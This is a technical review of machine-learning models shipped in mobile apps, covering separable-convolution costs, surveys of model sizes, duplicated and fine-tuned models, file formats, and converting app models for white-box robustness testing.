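MobileNet saves most of its computation by replacing ordinary convolutions with *depthwise-separable* ones. An ordinary convolution does two jobs at once, because each filter looks at a small patch of the picture and also mixes all the input channels. With a filter of k by k points, M input channels, N output channels and an output grid of D by D points, it needs

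D² · k² · M · N

multiplications.

The separable version splits the work into two steps. In the *depthwise* step, each input channel gets a single k by k filter of its own, which costs D² · k² · M multiplications. The *pointwise* step then mixes the channels at each point, using filters of one by one, and costs D² · M · N. The ratio of the separable cost to the ordinary cost is

(D² · k² · M + D² · M · N) / (D² · k² · M · N) = 1/N + 1/k².

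For example, the layers just after MobileNet's first convolution use 3 by 3 filters to turn a grid of 112 by 112 points with 32 channels into one with 64 channels.

| Method | Calculation | Multiplications | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 112² × 3² × 32 × 64 | 231.2 million | 18,432 |
| Depthwise step | 112² × 3² × 32 | 3.6 million | 288 |
| Pointwise step | 112² × 32 × 64 | 25.7 million | 2,048 |
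| Both separable steps | Sum of the two rows above | 29.3 million | 2,336 |

The separable version needs about one eighth as many multiplications and weights. It is less flexible because each filter applied to patches of the picture processes only one channel. The two versions are different functions with different weights, so a developer must retrain the model to switch between them.

Almeida and colleagues report that depthwise convolutions were less common than ordinary ones in apps, and suggest that developers avoided depthwise convolutions because they can reduce a model's accuracy. That seems at odds with the popularity of MobileNet, but the way they counted layers may explain some of the difference. Model files normally record a pointwise step as an ordinary convolution with a one-by-one filter. The first version of MobileNet has 13 depthwise layers, 13 pointwise layers and one full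 convolution at the start, so even this network appears to contain 14 ordinary convolutions and only 13 depthwise ones. A low share of depthwise layers is therefore weak evidence that developers avoided them.

### How small the models are

Surveys use "size" for at least four quantities. *File size* is the space a model takes up in storage. The *parameter count* is the number of learned weights, each of which takes four bytes at 32-bit precision. *Memory use* covers the weights and the intermediate results passed between layers. The *operation count* is the amount of arithmetic in one inference. A model can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, a model with few parameters may need many operations because it has to run the same filters over a large image.

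Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with benchmark models, using three of these measures. Later surveys supply further figures for file size.

| Survey and crawl date | Measure | Models in apps | MobileNet | Larger benchmark model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, September 2018 | File size | Median 1.6 MB, mean 2.5 MB | About 16 MB | VGG-16, about 500 MB |
| Xu and colleagues, September 2018 | Memory for weights and intermediate results | Median 2.47 MB | 54 MB | ResNet-50, about 200 MB |
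| Xu and colleagues, September 2018 | Operations per inference | Median 10 million | 500 million | ResNet-50, 4 billion |
| Wu and colleagues, June 2021 | File size | Median 396 KB, mean 1,270 KB | | |
| Hu and colleagues, up to September 2022 | Model size | Mean 0.45 MB | | |

The median app model in 2018 needed one fiftieth as many operations as MobileNet and one four-hundredth as many as ResNet-50. The single pair of separable layers in the worked example would take about three times as many multiplications as the entire median app model. Even MobileNet needed more memory and computation than 90% of the app models Xu and colleagues measured.

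The 2.47 MB figure refers to memory use, but it is easy to confuse with the mean file size in the same study, which was 2.5 MB. The difference matters when comparing models. MobileNet takes up about 16 MB in storage but 54 MB in memory, so roughly 70% of its memory must go to intermediate results. Its first layer alone outputs 112 × 112 × 32 numbers, which take up 1.6 MB at four bytes each, as much as the median app model's file.

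The memory and operation figures also come from a limited sample. Xu and colleagues could analyse only 98 models, and for these two measures they used only TensorFlow and ncnn models with a fixed input size. They left out models that accept pictures of any size, because the memory and operations these models need depend on the picture. The medians may not represent other formats, since the median TensorFlow file was 3.2 MB and the median TensorFlow Lite file only 0.75 MB.

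Wu and colleagues found an even smaller median file in 2021, at 396 KB, and about 90% of their models were under 3 MB. A 396 KB file can hold about 100,000 weights at 32-bit precision or 400,000 at 8-bit precision, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The 2021 median is about three quarters smaller than the 2018 median, but this doesn't show that models shrank by that much, because the two teams used different stores and Wu and colleagues' collection included hundreds of small face and body models from commercial kits.

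The mean of 0.45 MB on iPhones also reflects a few apps with large collections of models. Hu and colleagues found 1,883 models in 334 apps, but the median app had only two. Three photo and video apps, Facetune2 Editor (160), Gradient (95) and Video Star (51), contained about 16% of the total. Models took up an average of 1.7% of an app's size, but reached 46% in one audio editor.

Model size also varies widely between tasks. Among the 100 models that Wu and colleagues selected for testing, the median file size was 531 KB for style transformation, 6.7 MB for object detection and 8.7 MB for classification, while one model that compared faces took up 89 MB. The median classifier was therefore about 22 times the size of the median model in the whole collection, and about half the size of MobileNet. There were only 11 classifiers, all in TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite format, so the exact figure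 means little, but Almeida and colleagues also found classification among the heaviest vision tasks. Benchmark classifiers may therefore be closer in size to the classifiers in apps than the overall medians suggest.

Across all their models, Almeida and colleagues found that the number of parameters and the number of operations each varied by four orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten thousand. They suggest this is partly because models handle different amounts of data at once. A keyboard model may need only a couple of words to predict the next one, whereas an image model has to process a whole picture.

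How often a model runs also affects how large it can be. Almeida and colleagues estimated the energy for an hour-long video call in which a segmentation model separates the person from the background 15 times a second. On average, the models used 27 to 31% of a 4,000 mAh battery, depending on the processor, and the most demanding one used up to 96%. Predicting the next word for a day's worth of messages took less than 0.01% of the battery. A model that reads a bank card once can therefore use many more operations per run than one that processes live video.

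Xu and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers should test new ways of speeding up neural networks on the light models found in apps, because most researchers were using full-sized networks such as VGG. Some later work on phones still uses the older networks. *CrowdHMTware* (2025), which presents software for adapting models to mobile devices, reports experiments with ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for image classification. It also includes tests on sound, human activity and driver behaviour, a range closer to the variety of tasks in apps.

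These sizes all describe models found in apps up to 2022, and language models have since extended the range. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes adding a language model to a mobile app, lists candidates with files of 1.6 to 3.9 GB, at least a thousand times the 2018 median.

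## Copied and fine-tuned models

When many apps contain a MobileNet, their developers may have trained separate networks with the same design, fine-tuned the same public network, or shipped the same model file. Safety testers need to know which, because models with the same weights make the same errors on the same inputs.

### Four relations between models

| Relation | What the models share | How researchers can detect it | What they miss |
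|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file | Every byte | Checksum of the whole file | Copies with even one changed byte |
| Same weights in another format | The learned numbers | Checksum of each layer's weights | Weights that conversion has reordered or quantised |
| Fine-tuned from a common parent | Most of the architecture, and the weights of any layers left alone | Layer checksums, or a comparison of structure and then weights | Models in which retraining changed every layer |
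| Same architecture, trained separately | The arrangement of layers | Similar structure without matching weights | The difference from full retraining |

Surveys remove duplicate models by comparing checksums, which are hashes of the model files, but this misses duplicates when an app ships the same model in two formats. Almeida and colleagues found three apps using Qualcomm's SNPE runtime that shipped the same model in both Qualcomm's format and TensorFlow Lite format. Checksums of individual layers can reveal such a match, but only if both files store the weights in the same way. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt app models in another framework, they had to rearrange the weights because frameworks order array axes differently.

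*THEMIS* (2025) proposes that an app store mark models in advance and keep a database of trigger inputs with the outputs each marked model should give. By comparing outputs, the store could recognise a stolen copy even if the thief had encrypted the file. Surveys can't use this method on most existing apps because their models carry no such marks.

To find fine-tuned models, Huang and colleagues in their 2021 survey, and later Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, first looked for a public model with a structural similarity of at least 80%. They then compared the weights layer by layer and computed

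parametric similarity = R / N,

where N is the number of layer pairs compared and R is the longest unbroken run of pairs with identical weights. Huang and Chen give the example of a MobileNetV2 with 156 layers. If a developer keeps the first 154 and trains only the new layers at the end, the similarity is 154/156, or 98.7%.

In *feature extraction*, developers keep all of the original model except the final classifier. This suits developers with little data and a task close to the original one. Those with more data often retrain some earlier layers too. Huang and Chen describe a traffic-sign app whose developer used feature extraction on a MobileNet, a banknote reader whose developer retrained the top 28 layers, and a skin-cancer app whose developer retrained every layer.

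The method works poorly for models like the one in that skin-cancer app. If retraining changes every layer, no weights match, and the model looks just like one trained from scratch with MobileNet's design. Fine-tuning is the likelier explanation, since training from scratch takes far more data, but the file alone is not enough to confirm it. A long run of identical weights is much stronger evidence of copying, because separate training runs almost never produce the same weights.

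Structural comparison can also miss related models. Both studies counted two layers as matching only if their names, shapes and data types all agreed, so a renamed layer wouldn't match its original, and an 8-bit layer wouldn't match its 32-bit version. Huang and colleagues also looked for parent models only in TensorFlow Hub, which held 91 models at the time, so they would have missed any network fine-tuned from a model published elsewhere.

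### How common copying and fine-tuning are

Almeida and colleagues found 318 distinct models (19.1%) among their 1,666 model copies from April 2021. They also write that close to 80.9% of the models are shared across two or more apps. But 80.9% is 1 − 318/1,666, the share of copies left over after counting each distinct model once, which differs from the share of models that appear in two or more apps.

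Suppose a survey collects six copies of model A, two of model B, and one each of C and D. The ten copies include four unique models, so the redundant share is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. But eight of the ten copies (80%) have a duplicate, and two of the four unique models (50%) occur more than once. In the 2021 collection, at least 81% of the copies must have had a duplicate, possibly in the same app. The two published totals aren't enough to calculate what share of the unique models appeared in several apps.

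Almeida and colleagues then removed the duplicates and computed checksums for individual layers. Of the remaining models, 9.02% shared at least 20% of their weights with another model, and 4.2% differed from another model in at most three layers. If these are percentages of the 318 unique models, they represent about 29 and 13 models.

Comparisons with public models give much higher rates. Huang and colleagues examined 85 models that did not come unchanged from Google's Mobile Vision kit and found a close structural match on TensorFlow Hub for 43 of them (51%). Six of the 43 had a parametric similarity above 95%. Among ten MobileNet descendants the team examined more closely, parametric similarity ranged from 30%, for a model that judges whether fruit has gone bad, to 98%. All ten therefore probably inherited weights from a public parent.

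In the paper's introduction and conclusion, 61.18% of the 85 models (52) closely resemble a public model, but the results section and its table support a count of 43. The 52 probably comes from a separate comparison of the app models with one another, in which 234 of all 267 models resembled at least one other. Subtracting the 182 models from the Google kit leaves 52.

Huang and Chen extracted 1,345 TensorFlow Lite models from 394 of the 63,112 Google Play apps they had collected by April 2022. Of these models, 1,120 were unchanged parts of the Mobile Vision kit, and 280 of the 394 apps contained no others. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 contained a total of 56 fine-tuned models. Most of these were fine-tuned from MobileNet classifiers (24 models), the segmentation network DeepLabv3 (17) or a detector built on MobileNet (9).

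How common fine-tuning appears depends on which total is used. The 53 apps are 46% of the 114 apps but 13% of the 394. The 56 models are 25% of the 225 from outside the kit but 4% of all 1,345.

Outside the kit, then, the share of models with an identified public parent fell from 51% in the first study to 25% in the second. A stricter test cannot be the reason, because the second study's formula was more lenient:

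similarity = (n₁ + n₂ − d) / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of layers in the two models and d is the smallest number of layers that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one model into the other. If two 30-layer models differ in 12 positions, d is 12 and the score is 48/60, or 0.8, just enough to count as a match. The formula in the 2021 survey gives the same pair 2 × 18/60, or 0.6. The larger collection may have contained more networks with parents outside TensorFlow Hub, but Huang and Chen don't describe the 169 models they left unmatched. The two collections also probably overlap, since the numbers of models per parent are almost the same except for DeepLabv3, so the second study is weak confirmation of the first.

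The 9.02% from layer checksums is lower because Almeida and colleagues compared app models with each other. They could not detect a fine-tuned MobileNet unless the collection also contained a related model with the same weights, so their figure probably understates fine-tuning. The 25% and 51% could be too high or too low, because they leave out parents from other libraries but may include networks that developers trained from scratch to a public design.

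### Software kits

Most of the copying comes from vendors' software kits. Google's Mobile Vision kit alone supplied 83% of the models that Huang and Chen extracted. *Beyond the Model* (2023), a study of attacks on the code that prepares a model's input, used 517 deep-learning apps from Google Play. Of these, 320 (62%) contained another Google kit, ML Kit.

Commercial kits also spread the same models across apps in Chinese stores. Before February 2020, Sun and colleagues found that 75% of the encrypted models on Google Play were unique, compared with 50% in Tencent's store and 19% in 360 Mobile Assistant. Across the stores, 82% of SenseTime's encrypted models were shared between apps, and one of its liveness detectors appeared in 81 apps.

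Price helps to explain this. Sun and colleagues estimated that employing five engineers for a year, plus data and computing, would cost at least $772,040. Megvii charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app run its models offline. An app company that buys such a licence gets a working feature but may know little about the model behind it.

Some sharing of models between apps is unlicensed. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. Huang and colleagues found seven pairs of identical models outside the Google kit, each pair split between two apps. They could not tell whether both developers had downloaded the same public model or one had copied the other's app.

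### One defect, many apps

When apps share a model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness in many of them. Sun and colleagues extracted models from 18 protected apps and found that 347 apps in total used them. That is 40% of the 866 apps with protected models, although the paper gives 43%. Of the 347 apps, 79 used the same Caffe-format model.

Apps can also share a weakness in the code around the model. *Beyond the Model* describes one method that was used to insert malicious code into 261 of the 320 apps with ML Kit, without any knowledge of a model's structure. Checking each model's weights would not have revealed this weakness.

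The same concentration makes testing easier. Thoroughly testing the face, barcode and text models in the Mobile Vision kit would cover 83% of the model copies in Huang and Chen's collection, including every model extracted from 280 of the 394 apps. Testers would still have to check each app's preprocessing.

When a vendor fixes a model in its kit, the fix can help many apps, but it reaches an app's users only after its developer adopts the new version and releases an update. Wu and colleagues found a mix of kit versions in use, so a flawed model could remain in apps long after the vendor replaced it.

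For fine-tuned models, both effects are weaker. Repairing a public parent doesn't fix its existing descendants until their developers retrain them, and a test of the parent doesn't cover the new final layers. Across the ten MobileNet descendants in the 2021 survey, the average success rate of the same eleven attacks ranged from 4% to 57% of altered pictures. The survey used only ten pictures per model, and each model had its own task, but the range is wide enough to show that sharing a parent doesn't guarantee similar results.

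### Why 100 copies are not 100 observations

Suppose that 30% of independently built face detectors fail in dim light. A researcher who tests 100 of them should find about 30 failures, and in roughly 95% of such studies the count will be between 21 and 39. If all 100 are copies of one detector, there is a 70% chance that none will fail and a 30% chance that all will. Testing the other 99 after the first adds nothing to the estimate of how often face detectors fail.

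Partial relationships fall between these extremes. Take n models in families of m members each, and let ρ be the correlation between the test results of two members of the same family. If the true failure rate is p, the variance of the measured rate is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets shows how much precision the family ties cost. Dividing by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated models that would provide an equally precise estimate:

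n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

| Sample of 100 models | Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated models | 0 | 100 |
| 10 families of 10 fine-tuned relatives | 0.5 | 18 |
| 10 families of 10 identical copies | 1 | 10 |
| 100 copies of one model | 1 | 1 |

The 0.5 is only an illustration, as none of the surveys measured ρ. Huang and Chen's 56 fine-tuned models would be equivalent to 56 independent observations if relatives failed independently. If relatives always failed together, the equivalent number would be the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared family sizes. Treating the MobileNet classifiers as one family, that is 56²/956, or about 3. The varied results of the ten MobileNet descendants suggest that the true figure is well above 3, though probably below 56.

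Wu and colleagues removed identical files before testing, but the models that remain after this step can still be closely related. Of their 100 test models, 54 performed style transformation, and an app that offers several picture styles may contain a separately trained version of the same network for each style. If many of the 54 came from such apps, the failure rate for the whole sample would depend heavily on a few designs.

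## File formats, runtimes and custom operators

Two apps can contain the same network in different file formats, and most research tools read only a few formats. Once testers have opened a model, some formats allow a white-box attack straight away, while others first need a conversion that often fails.

### What a model file holds

A TensorFlow Lite file lists the model's arrays, called tensors, with the shape and number type of each. Some tensors contain the weights, and others are placeholders for the input, output and intermediate results. The file also lists the operators in the order they run, with each operator's type, its settings and the tensors it reads and writes. Google publishes this layout, and *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use it to turn a model file into readable text.

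Readers can work out some details that the file does not state. For example, a weight tensor of shape (64, 3, 3, 32) belongs to a convolution with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 points in 32 channels.

An ncnn model usually has one file for the graph and another for the weights, so a tester who finds only one has an incomplete model. Several frameworks also share file extensions. In the list Almeida and colleagues compiled for their tool, ".pb" appears under six frameworks, including TensorFlow, Caffe2 and ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks.

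The file usually leaves three things to the app. One is *normalisation*, the rescaling of pixel values before the model sees them. An app typically computes

x = (p − m) / s,

where p is a pixel value from 0 to 255, and m and s are constants fixed when the model was trained. With m = 0 and s = 255, the results run from 0 to 1. With m = s = 127.5, they run from −1 to 1. A pixel value of 51 becomes 0.2 under the first convention and −0.6 under the second. The model accepts both numbers without an error message, but only one of them matches its training.

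The app also handles resizing. The input tensor gives the final dimensions, such as 224 by 224 pixels, but a developer can either crop or squash the picture to fit. Finally, the app supplies the labels. Deng and colleagues found 43 apps that used the numbering of a public dataset, such as COCO, in which 1 means "person". TensorFlow Lite lets developers attach labels and normalisation constants to a model file, but this is optional.

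These gaps affect most models. Deng and colleagues could run standard attack tools without changes on only 21 of their 177 unique, unprotected models in open formats. They first had to adapt the input for the other 156 (88%), for example by adding the right normalisation.

### Why an inference file gives no gradients

Researchers usually share a model as a *checkpoint*, a file of weights that comes with code for rebuilding the architecture. When a framework such as PyTorch runs the rebuilt model, it can record every operation and keep the intermediate results. It also has a rule for differentiating each operator, so it can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights or the input pixels.

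The standard TensorFlow Lite runtime has code to run each operator forwards but generally not to differentiate it. It also saves memory by overwriting intermediate results that later operators don't need, but backpropagation requires many of those results.

Neither file stores the gradients themselves, because they depend on the input. Take a layer that computes y = Wx + b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradient with respect to x is

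Wᵀg,

where Wᵀ is the weight matrix W with its rows and columns exchanged. The TensorFlow Lite file contains W, just as the checkpoint does. For ordinary layers, then, the attacker lacks suitable software but has all the necessary information.

Without that software, a tester can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For input value i, the estimate is

[J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

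where J is the loss, h is a small number and eᵢ is an array with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a full estimate needs 301,056 runs of the model. Backpropagation gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Black-box attacks use shortcuts that need far fewer runs than this, but the difference explains why testers go to the trouble of converting app models.

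Some mobile formats support training as well as inference. Hu and colleagues listed 15 frameworks with iPhone support in September 2022 and classed nine as able to train models. TensorFlow Lite has supported training on the phone since TensorFlow 2.7, released in November 2021. Deng and colleagues found no model that used this feature, but their crawl ended a month before the release. Almeida and colleagues looked for an earlier method of fine-tuning on the phone in their April 2021 crawl and found no sign of it.

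### Which formats apps use

The surveys agree that TensorFlow Lite is common on Android but disagree widely about its share.

| Survey and crawl date | Models counted | TensorFlow Lite | TensorFlow | Caffe | ncnn | Core ML | Vendors' own formats | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues, April 2021 | 1,666 copies in Android apps | 86.2% | 0.3% | 10.6% | 2.8% | None | 0.2% | None |
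| Deng and colleagues, May 2020 to October 2021 | 960 copies in Android apps | 35.1% | 16.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% | None | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, same crawl | 245 unique models | 52.2% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 7.8% | None | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, up to September 2022 | 1,744 models in iPhone apps | 22.9% | 19.2% | In "Other" | In "Other" | 36.6% | In "Other" | 21.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, Android versions of those apps | 1,642 models | 20.8% | 48.1% | In "Other" | In "Other" | None | 16.8% | 14.3% |

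Vendors' own formats account for part of the gap between the first two rows. Deng and colleagues counted 238 copies in formats from SenseTime, Megvii, Sensory (a speech and face-recognition company) and a few others. Without these copies, TensorFlow Lite's share would rise from 35% to 47%, still far below 86%.

The choice of stores probably explains much of the rest. Almost two thirds of Deng and colleagues' apps came from outside Google Play. Their collection included 54 model copies for Baidu's Paddle Lite and 34 for Alibaba's MNN, two runtimes that don't appear in the Google Play results. Google's Mobile Vision kit, which puts identical TensorFlow Lite files into many apps, probably also raised TensorFlow Lite's share on Google Play. The 86% figure is therefore reasonable for readable model copies in popular Google Play apps in 2021, but a poor estimate for Android models in general.

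The last row of the table is doubtful because it shows TensorFlow as more than twice as common as TensorFlow Lite, yet Hu and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that .tflite is the most used format in Android apps. They may have swapped the two figures. Their 16.8% includes models from the XGBoost library and models that developers had compressed or obfuscated, as well as vendors' formats.

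Caffe's share is surprising because Facebook's Caffe2 replaced it in 2017. Almeida and colleagues nevertheless found 1.69 times as many Caffe models in April 2021 as in February 2020 (176 copies, up from about 104). Caffe's share fell from about 13% to 11% over the same period because TensorFlow Lite grew faster. They saw Caffe's continued use as evidence that apps are slow to adopt research software.

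More copies of Caffe models don't necessarily mean that developers were still building new ones. If a vendor keeps an old model in its software kit, every new customer adds another copy. Sun and colleagues had already found one Caffe model in 79 apps. Either way, a testing tool that supports only current frameworks will miss some of the models on people's phones.

### iPhone apps and their Android versions

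A developer who uses Apple's Core ML on the iPhone needs another format for Android. The developer could keep the same weights by converting the model, but few developers seem to do this. Hu and colleagues compared 334 iPhone apps that contained models with their Android versions. In 125 pairs (37%), the two versions had entirely different models, and in another 68 (20%), the Android version had none. Only 22 pairs (7%) had exactly the same models, and 21 shared some. Hu and colleagues do not account for the other 98 pairs.

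Of the 1,883 iPhone models, 332 (17.6%) also appeared in the Android version of the app. Both versions used the same framework for 270 of these, while the other 62 were TensorFlow Lite models on Android and Core ML models on the iPhone. Hu and colleagues could not read the Core ML weights directly, so they tried to convert the Android model to Core ML and compare the results. If that failed, they gave both models the same inputs and counted them as the same only if the structures matched and the outputs were identical.

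To find out why the models differed, the team studied 62 app pairs more closely. For each of 226 AI models in the iPhone apps, they looked for what the Android version used instead.

| What the Android version did | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a different on-device model | 58 | 25.7% |
| Left out the feature | 55 | 24.3% |
| Used the same model | 45 | 19.9% |
| Used a cloud service, according to the study | 34 | 15.0% |
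| Obfuscated or encrypted the model | 24 | 10.6% |
| Could not be determined | 10 | 4.4% |

The chat app Hello Pal detected faces with SenseTime's software on the iPhone and Google's on Android. TikTok used its own models for detecting faces and estimating age on both systems. Hu and colleagues found that models shared between an app's iPhone and Android versions tended to be ones the company had built for its own features. For general jobs such as reading text, developers more often used whatever was convenient on each system. They also suggest that separate teams often write the two versions, and that Android phones vary so much in hardware that some developers avoid running models on them.

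These explanations are informed guesses. Three app developers examined the files and ran the apps for the study, but they did not interview the people who had made the choices. The share of models common to both platforms may also be too low. If all 24 protected Android models were the same as their iPhone counterparts, the total would rise from 45 to 69, or 31%.

The cloud figure is uncertain because Hu and colleagues treated a Google library, play-services-mlkit-text-recognition, as a sign that an app used the cloud. That library runs on the phone, using a model that Google Play Services downloads separately from the app. Some of the 34 models in this group were therefore probably replaced by other on-device models rather than moved to a server.

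Because the Android and iPhone versions of an app rarely share models, safety tests of the Android version usually provide little evidence about the iPhone version. The 62 converted models are an exception. Testers can study their weights in the Android file, even where Core ML hides them, and apply the findings to the iPhone version.

### Built-in, fused, runtime-specific and custom operators

A *built-in* operator, such as an ordinary convolution, is one whose routine comes with the runtime. App models mostly use built-in operators. Almeida and colleagues found that convolutions made up 34% of the layers in image models, 20% in audio models and 10% in text models.

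A *fused* operator does the work of several layers in one step, which saves the phone from writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. A common case is a convolution followed by batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values to make training more stable. Together they compute

y = γ · (Wx + b − μ) / σ + β,

where γ, μ, σ and β are fixed numbers once training is over. The converter can absorb them into a new weight and a new constant:

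W′ = γW / σ and b′ = γ(b − μ) / σ + β.

The phone then computes only W′x + b′. With W = 3, b = 1, μ = 5, σ = 4, γ = 2 and β = 0.5, the new values are W′ = 1.5 and b′ = −1.5. For an input of 4, both versions give 4.5.

Fusion changes a model's layer count but not its output, apart from tiny rounding differences. Converters often also fuse activations, the simple functions that follow most layers, such as replacing negative values with zero. Almeida and colleagues note that activations appear as separate layers in some frameworks and not in others. A difference in layer count between an app model and a research model can therefore be due to the converter as much as the design.

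A *runtime-specific* operator exists in one runtime but has no direct equivalent in another. It may do something as ordinary as SpaceToDepth, which rearranges blocks of pixels into extra channels. One of the standard conversion tools that Zhou and colleagues tried had no rule for that operator. The problem also arises when developers want to use a phone's specialised chips. Qualcomm's runtime, SNPE, converts models to its own .dlc format and sends operators that a chip does not support back to the main processor.

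Almeida and colleagues tested several such runtimes on a development board but didn't compare all of them directly, because too few models were compatible with every one. With SNPE, models ran on average 5.7 times as fast on the board's signal processor as on its main processor, although the signal processor used 8-bit numbers and the main processor used 32-bit. Only three apps in the 2021 crawl used SNPE, apparently because most developers preferred a file that would run on any phone.

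A *custom* operator is one the developer adds to those the runtime supplies. The model file contains its name and settings, but the calculation is in the app's compiled code. A tester can look up the formula for a built-in operator, but has to find a custom operator's code and work out what it does, or guess from the name.

Deng and colleagues found 12 kinds of custom operator across 20 models. One, in Google's augmented-reality app, was called MaxPoolingWithArgmax2D. Ordinary max pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 3, 8, 1 and 5, the result is 8. The custom version also outputs the position of the 8, so a later layer can put the value back in the right place when it enlarges the grid.

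Deng and colleagues classify custom operators as a form of protection, because an attacker who doesn't know how they work cannot run the model. This one would offer little protection, because its name describes what it does and PyTorch has a pooling function that returns the same positions. Two others on their list, StrSim and TextEncoder3, would be harder to reproduce from the name alone.

The paper does not make clear whether the 20 models with custom operators are unique models or copies. Custom operators were uncommon either way, in 8% of the 245 unique models or 2% of the 960 copies.

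### Converting app models for white-box tests

Zhou and colleagues measured how often standard tools can convert TensorFlow Lite models from apps into PyTorch models that yield gradients. They downloaded 173,905 Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674 of them, and extracted 244 models from those.

The conversion used tf2onnx to translate each model into ONNX, then onnx2pytorch to translate the result into PyTorch. Only 16 of the 244 models (6.6%) were successfully converted to PyTorch.

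The team then sorted the errors by cause and built a tool, REOM, that repairs the ONNX version before the second stage.

| Cause of the error | Kinds of operator involved | Errors | Resolved with REOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion adds steps that PyTorch's converter cannot handle | Quantisation, rearranging arrays | 156 | 156 |
| The converter has no rule for an operator, but an equivalent exists | Quantisation, data processing, arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
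| The operator is custom or deprecated | Custom, deprecated | 24 | 6 |
| The converter assigns the wrong inputs or settings | Rearranging arrays, arithmetic | 18 | 18 |

These errors add up to 298, although the paper's text gives 289. The total exceeds the 228 failed models because one model can have several errors.

The largest group comes from the way phones store weights. A quantised file may contain a weight as a whole number q from 0 to 255, together with a scale s and a zero point z. The actual value is

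w = (q − z) × s.

When tf2onnx translates such a model, it keeps q and adds an operator that performs this calculation each time the model runs. The second tool accepts only a plain list of weights, so it fails when it reaches the operator. REOM does the calculation once, stores the results as ordinary weights and deletes the operator. It does the same with added steps that reshape or reorder the weights.

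This repair also resolves an objection from Deng and colleagues, who believed that nobody could turn a TensorFlow Lite model back into its TensorFlow original, because quantisation rounds the weights and the lost digits cannot be recovered. For example, if the original weight was 0.1234, the scale is 0.01 and the zero point is 128, the file stores 140, which converts back to 0.12. The remaining 0.0034 is lost, but the model on the phone also uses 0.12. An attacker needs a copy of the phone's model, and the more precise original would be a slightly worse match.

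For the second group, REOM replaces an operator that has no rule with a combination of simpler ones. For example, an operator that quantises intermediate results divides each number by the scale, adds the zero point and turns the result into a whole number from 0 to 255. REOM replaces it with a division, an addition and a step that limits values to that range. The results stay as decimals, so PyTorch can compute gradients through all three steps, but the output differs slightly from the phone's.

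Custom and deprecated operators need a different approach, because no fixed list of replacements can cover names that developers invent. REOM first looks for a standard operator with a similar name, using the score

2K / (n₁ + n₂),

where K is the number of matching characters and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two names. It then substitutes the best candidate and runs the old and new models on 100 random inputs. If the distance between their outputs is at most 0.1, it accepts the replacement.

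With a fairly generous limit of 0.1, the method worked for six of the 24 models with such operators. Only two passed at 0.01, and none at 0.001. All 24 passed with a limit of 100, but at that setting REOM would accept replacements that do something entirely different.

In total, REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). Under the stricter limit of 0.01, the total would still have been 222 (91%). The paper describes the 18 errors in inputs and settings as needing case-by-case solutions but does not explain how the team fixed them, so the process may have required more manual work than the overall figure suggests.

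Zhou and colleagues compared the outputs of converted and original models on random inputs. The average difference was usually below 0.1% of the output range, though it reached 8% for some models. They also tested nine image classifiers, taken from an earlier app survey and from TensorFlow Hub, on labelled pictures. For eight of them, the converted version's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original's. The accuracy of the ninth, which recognises cassava diseases, fell from 93.1% to 91.8%. The converted models were close enough to the originals that white-box attacks prepared on them fooled the originals much more often than attacks prepared on similar public models did.

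### How much custom operators explain

Custom operators caused few of the original failures. Of the 228 models that the standard tools could not convert, at most 24 (about 11%) contained a custom or deprecated operator. The other 204 failed only because of mismatches between formats. The count stayed at 24 after REOM removed the other errors, so those errors had not been hiding more custom operators.

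Even 24 is probably too high for custom operators alone. The group includes deprecated operators, which Google once supplied and later dropped, and the paper doesn't count the two kinds separately. Its example of an unsupported operator is TFL_L2_NORMALIZATION, which scales a list of numbers so that their squares add up to 1. TensorFlow Lite has this operator built in, but the conversion tool had no rule for it. REOM found a standard ONNX operator that does the same job.

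All 18 models that REOM could not convert had a custom or deprecated operator that it could not match. These models, about 7% of the collection, therefore could not be tested automatically with white-box methods. Custom and deprecated operators are a minor reason why standard tools fail on app models, but they are the main obstacle once a tool solves the format problems.

Quantisation's share of the failures is harder to estimate. It contributed to the two largest groups, which total 256 errors, but both groups also include errors from other causes. An unquantised model can fail in the same way, because tf2onnx also adds steps that reorder array axes, and onnx2pytorch cannot handle those either. The published numbers establish only that quantisation was involved in between a few and 256 of the 298 errors.

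Duplicate models could also distort all these percentages. Zhou and colleagues describe how they collected the 244 models but do not mention removing identical files. A few software kits supply most of the TensorFlow Lite models in Google Play apps, so one popular model may have produced the same error dozens of times.

A smaller experiment suggests that the formats, not the apps, cause most of the failures. Zhou and colleagues took ten well-known research models, none of which had been in an app, from a public collection for Caffe2, Facebook's former framework for phones. Existing tools converted only two of them, and with REOM's repairs the number rose to nine. When an attack tool rejects a model from an app, the most likely reason is that the model is in a format made for phones, and the same tool might reject ResNet-50 in that format.

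### Models compiled into program code

Some developers compile the whole model into machine code. A program such as Xiaomi's MACE can turn the model's graph into C++ code, which the developer compiles with the rest of the app. Compilers such as TVM produce code tuned to a particular processor. The app package then has no list of operators for a converter to read, because each convolution has become a set of loops over memory addresses, often merged with the loops of neighbouring layers.

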